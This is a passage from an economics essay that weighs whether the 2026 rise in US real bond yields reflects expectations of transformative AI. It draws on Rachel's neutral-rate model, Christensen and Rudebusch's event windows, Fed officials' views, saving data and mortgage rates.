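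The gap between 10-year and 30-year TIPS yields is also ordinary. It was 0.38 points on 12 November, almost exactly the 0.4-point average that Barsky and Easton treated as a term premium. During the 2010s it was more than 0.6 points.

If investors saw a higher chance of transformative AI in every coming year, yields at all maturities would rise by about the same amount, which is close to what happened. A higher neutral rate would have the same effect, whatever its cause. The pattern is therefore consistent with either explanation, but not with a boom that investors expect only in the distant future.

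### How much a model attributes to AI

Rachel's model of the advanced economies starts in 1970, with a safe neutral rate of about 5%. Slower growth, longer retirements and other trends bring it down to roughly zero in the long run. Wealth rises from three to more than six times yearly GDP, mostly because households want to hold more of it at any given interest rate.

He also finds that, by the eve of the pandemic, yields had fallen further than the neutral rate had. Perhaps half of the later jump in yields was therefore a correction, which needs no new cause. To explain the other half, he tries six scenarios: AI, deglobalisation, rearmament, more investment in intangible assets, debt-financed social security, and lasting inflation risk.

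AI and inflation risk have the largest effects, at about one percentage point each. Either would lift his baseline from 0.6% to 1.6%, very near the New York Fed's estimate for the United States, so we can't tell from the level of the neutral rate which of them is responsible. But inflation risk raises the rate almost at once, because investors stop paying extra for the safety of government bonds, while the AI boom takes several years to have its full effect.

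A jump within a few months looks more like the inflation scenario. But the loss of safety should show up more in ordinary Treasuries than in inflation-indexed bonds, where most of the 2026 increase occurred, so neither scenario fits very well by itself.

The figure for AI also depends on how large a boom Rachel assumes. He uses the scenarios to translate assumptions into interest rates and declines to say how likely each one is. His model shows that AI could have raised the neutral rate by a percentage point, but not that it has. Rates would return to their levels before the 2008 crisis only if several of the scenarios came true together or one of them were stronger than he assumes.

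Ageing mostly lowers real interest rates. Without new forces, Rachel expects the neutral rate to keep falling gently. If ageing societies run down their savings, as Cowen expects, rates could eventually rise, but ageing is far too gradual to explain an increase between June and November. Rachel's model leaves out inequality, which other economists think may have lowered the neutral rate by around a percentage point over thirty years.

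### How much the timing of news attributes to AI

Christensen and Rudebusch use the dates on which rates moved to look for causes. They use four models of bond prices to estimate, for every trading day, the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models strip out the term premium and, in some cases, the liquidity premium. The researchers then add up the changes in this expected rate in three-day windows around AI releases, around budget news, and around Fed meetings. If budget news caused the rise in the neutral rate since 2020, most of that rise should fall within the budget windows.

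| Windows | Contribution to the rise of about 1 point |
|---|---|
| AI releases | −0.23 to −0.35 points |
| Budget news | about +0.2 points |
| Fed meetings | none, or slightly negative |

The budget figure is probably somewhat high, because Christensen and Rudebusch were generous in choosing which events to count. Unless the windows overlap a lot, the days outside them account for more than the entire increase. The two economists call the rise a puzzle.

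The same method had worked well for the earlier decline. Hillenbrand (2025) found that essentially all of the fall in long-term rates before the pandemic occurred in the days around Fed meetings, and Christensen and Rudebusch confirm this for their four estimates. Hillenbrand interprets this to mean that investors wait until those meetings to react to news of every kind. If they had continued to do so, the Fed windows would have captured the influence of AI and government debt after 2020, even if the other windows missed it. The Fed windows captured nothing, so either investors no longer wait for the meetings or they absorb the cause gradually.

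Markets seem quite likely to absorb news about the demand for funds gradually. Investors learn how much Meta or Oracle will borrow from quarterly results, bond sales and construction permits spread over the whole year, not from chatbot releases. Three-day windows around thirty releases would cover only 90 of the roughly 1,500 trading days between 2020 and 2025. Government debt also accumulates on days without any budget news.

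The result is stronger evidence against the other cause, lower saving by people who expect AI to make them rich. A release that brings powerful AI closer should strengthen that expectation and raise yields, but yields fell around releases. However, the study's data end in 2025, so they don't cover the jump in 2026.

### Why central bankers disagree

Fed officials draw opposite conclusions about AI and the neutral rate. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Barr modestly raised his estimate of the long-run neutral rate in 2025 because of higher productivity. Cook thinks strong investment may already have raised the neutral rate. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, calls AI "structurally disinflationary". He and Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor, argue that AI lets companies produce so much more that the Fed can keep rates lower for some time without overheating the economy.

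Part of this disagreement comes from confusing inflation with the real rate. Suppose the neutral real rate is 1% and inflation is 3%, so the neutral nominal rate is 4%. If AI cuts costs and brings inflation down to 2%, the Fed can lower its nominal rate to 3% without changing the real rate. For the *real* neutral rate to fall, AI has to raise what the economy can produce by more than it raises what people and companies want to buy. That is possible for a while, but it is hard to sustain if people begin to count on higher incomes, because under the Ramsey rule faster expected income growth raises the real rate.

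The evidence so far favours Barr. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed told Horwich that AI has added more to demand than to the economy's capacity. Companies have used AI most in software. Software prices had usually fallen over time, but they have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived, partly because the official index includes storage devices, which data centres have made expensive. One of the better measures of American productivity, from the San Francisco Fed, has been trending down since 2024. Even if AI makes programmers and office workers more productive, McKay doubts that this will make data centres easier to build. The Fed raised rates in the autumn, even with Warsh as its chair.

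In a Clark Center poll in February 2026, nearly 60% of the economists surveyed thought AI's effect would be negligible in either direction.

Cristina Arellano, also of the Minneapolis Fed, has a more specific reason to expect a small effect. Technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption, and the neutral rate depends on consumption growth. If the boom consists of companies selling chips and computing power to one another, household consumption need not grow any faster, and the g in the Ramsey rule stays the same. This holds only while the boom is confined to construction. The companies are building because they expect customers eventually, and consumption should grow when those customers arrive.

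### Whether households are saving less

Horwich reports that the American personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI came to the public's attention and is now near its historical low. People who expect to become rich would save less in this way to smooth their consumption. If many people were saving more for fear of losing their jobs to AI, we would see the opposite, so precautionary saving isn't currently holding American interest rates down.

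But neither McKay nor Arellano thinks households are acting on a forecast of AI wealth. Consumer sentiment is low, and Arellano mentions new graduates as a group with little reason to spend. Inflation is well above the Fed's target, and a family that draws on its savings because food and fuel cost more also lowers the saving rate.

Share prices are the better-documented route from AI to spending. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026, mostly because of technology companies associated with AI. McKay estimates the extra spending at 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year. Disposable income is about three quarters of GDP, so this would lower the saving rate by roughly 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. The wealthiest tenth of households own almost 90% of the shares and funds, so they are doing most of the extra spending.

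This is a kind of consumption smoothing, although the shareholders who spend the money need not have any view about AI. The effect is much easier to reverse than a settled expectation of wealth. If share prices fell by a third, a good part of the extra spending would disappear, even among people whose view of AI had not changed.

The effect of share gains is smaller than that of AI investment, which pushes up the interest rate by the same amount per dollar. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest data-centre investors will spend $600 billion more in 2026 than in 2022. That is a little under 2% of American GDP, and two to four times McKay's estimate for share gains. Some of the money goes to data centres abroad, which narrows the difference, but AI investment probably still has the larger effect.

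### Signs of displaced investment

Total investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, so something has offset the spending on data centres. McKay points out that extra demand from AI companies alone would have raised the share. It would have fallen if lower saving were the only change.

AI investment and government borrowing could together produce high rates and flat total investment, even if no household expected to be rich or had changed its plans because of AI.

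Housing has lost the most share of investment, followed by other construction. The average 30-year mortgage rate reached 7.28% on 19 November 2026, up from 6.26% a year earlier, according to *US-Staatsanleihen und Hypothekenzinsen* (2026), also from Aktiencheck. The increase adds about $270, or 11%, to the monthly payment on a $400,000 loan. Over the same year the 10-year real yield rose by about one percentage point. For a chip that loses a fifth of its value every year, an extra point raises the yearly cost of use by only about 4%. Homebuilders are therefore cutting back first, as the theory of user costs predicts, but they would do so whether AI, government debt or the Fed had caused the rise in rates.

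Data centres can also displace other activity even when interest rates don't change. They compete for memory chips, steel, electricity and building materials, which raises prices for other buyers. Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% in June 2026, and both Apple and Nintendo blamed the cost of memory and storage. McKay thinks this pressure on prices could last longer than most supply shocks, since the construction may run for years and cost trillions. If it feeds into general inflation, the Fed has a reason to raise rates, and AI investment would then raise the real rate in a second way that doesn't depend on saving.

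Higher rates show little sign yet of slowing AI projects. In August, Horwich still cited projections of nearly $1 trillion in spending by 2027. Much of the rise in real yields has come since then, and half a percentage point won't make a company cancel a data centre it began planning in 2025. Trouble in the markets where AI companies raise money could matter more. *US-Staatsanleihen* describes share and credit markets as under pressure in November, while investors moved into Treasuries for safety. An AI company that relies on selling shares or corporate bonds could find it harder to raise money in a month like that, even as the government's borrowing costs fall.

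### What higher rates do to the 2023 argument

Chow and colleagues based their argument on low real interest rates, but rates are no longer low. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 2.8% in a world without transformative AI. The monthly average stayed below that level between February 2010 and May 2026. By 20 August, the Treasury was selling 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%.

How much AI could be adding to today's yield depends on what the yield would be without it. The earlier ceiling on AI's effect, −ln(1−p)/30, also gives the smallest probability p that could explain a given gap between the two yields. The table applies this to the 3.24% yield on 12 November, assuming AI accounts for the whole gap.

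| Assumed yield without AI | Gap | Smallest chance of transformative AI within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (Chow and colleagues' model) | 0.4 points | 12% |
| 1.4% (January 2023) | 1.8 points | 42% |
| 1.1% (average of the 2010s) | 2.2 points | 48% |

Somebody who considers the 2010s normal can infer a roughly even chance of transformative AI from the same bond price that implies a one-in-eight chance to somebody who trusts the model. If the yield would be 3.3% or more without AI, which would have been unremarkable in 2001, there is no gap left for AI to explain. The table therefore shows how little we can infer from the yield unless we can measure its other causes, and is not an estimate of what investors believe. Christensen and Rudebusch tried to measure those causes but could account for only a fifth of the increase up to 2025.

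The higher yields are also easier to reconcile with short timelines. Under the essay's mix of growth and extinction, a 25% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add about 1.9 percentage points to a 10-year yield. In January 2023, the yield without AI would have had to be about −0.6%, lower than in most of the 2010s. Today it would have to be about 1%, which is between the average of the 2010s and the average before the financial crisis. A forecaster who puts the chance at 25% no longer has to think that bond yields imply a different one.

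The disagreement remains even at a 50% chance, which would add four to five percentage points to the 10-year real yield. Without AI, the yield would then have to be between −1% and −2% now. The lowest monthly average in FRED's data from 2003 to 2024 is −1.07%, from August 2021, when the Fed was holding its rate near zero and buying large quantities of bonds. With the Fed's rate now near 4% and the economy growing quickly, a yield that low without AI is very hard to believe.
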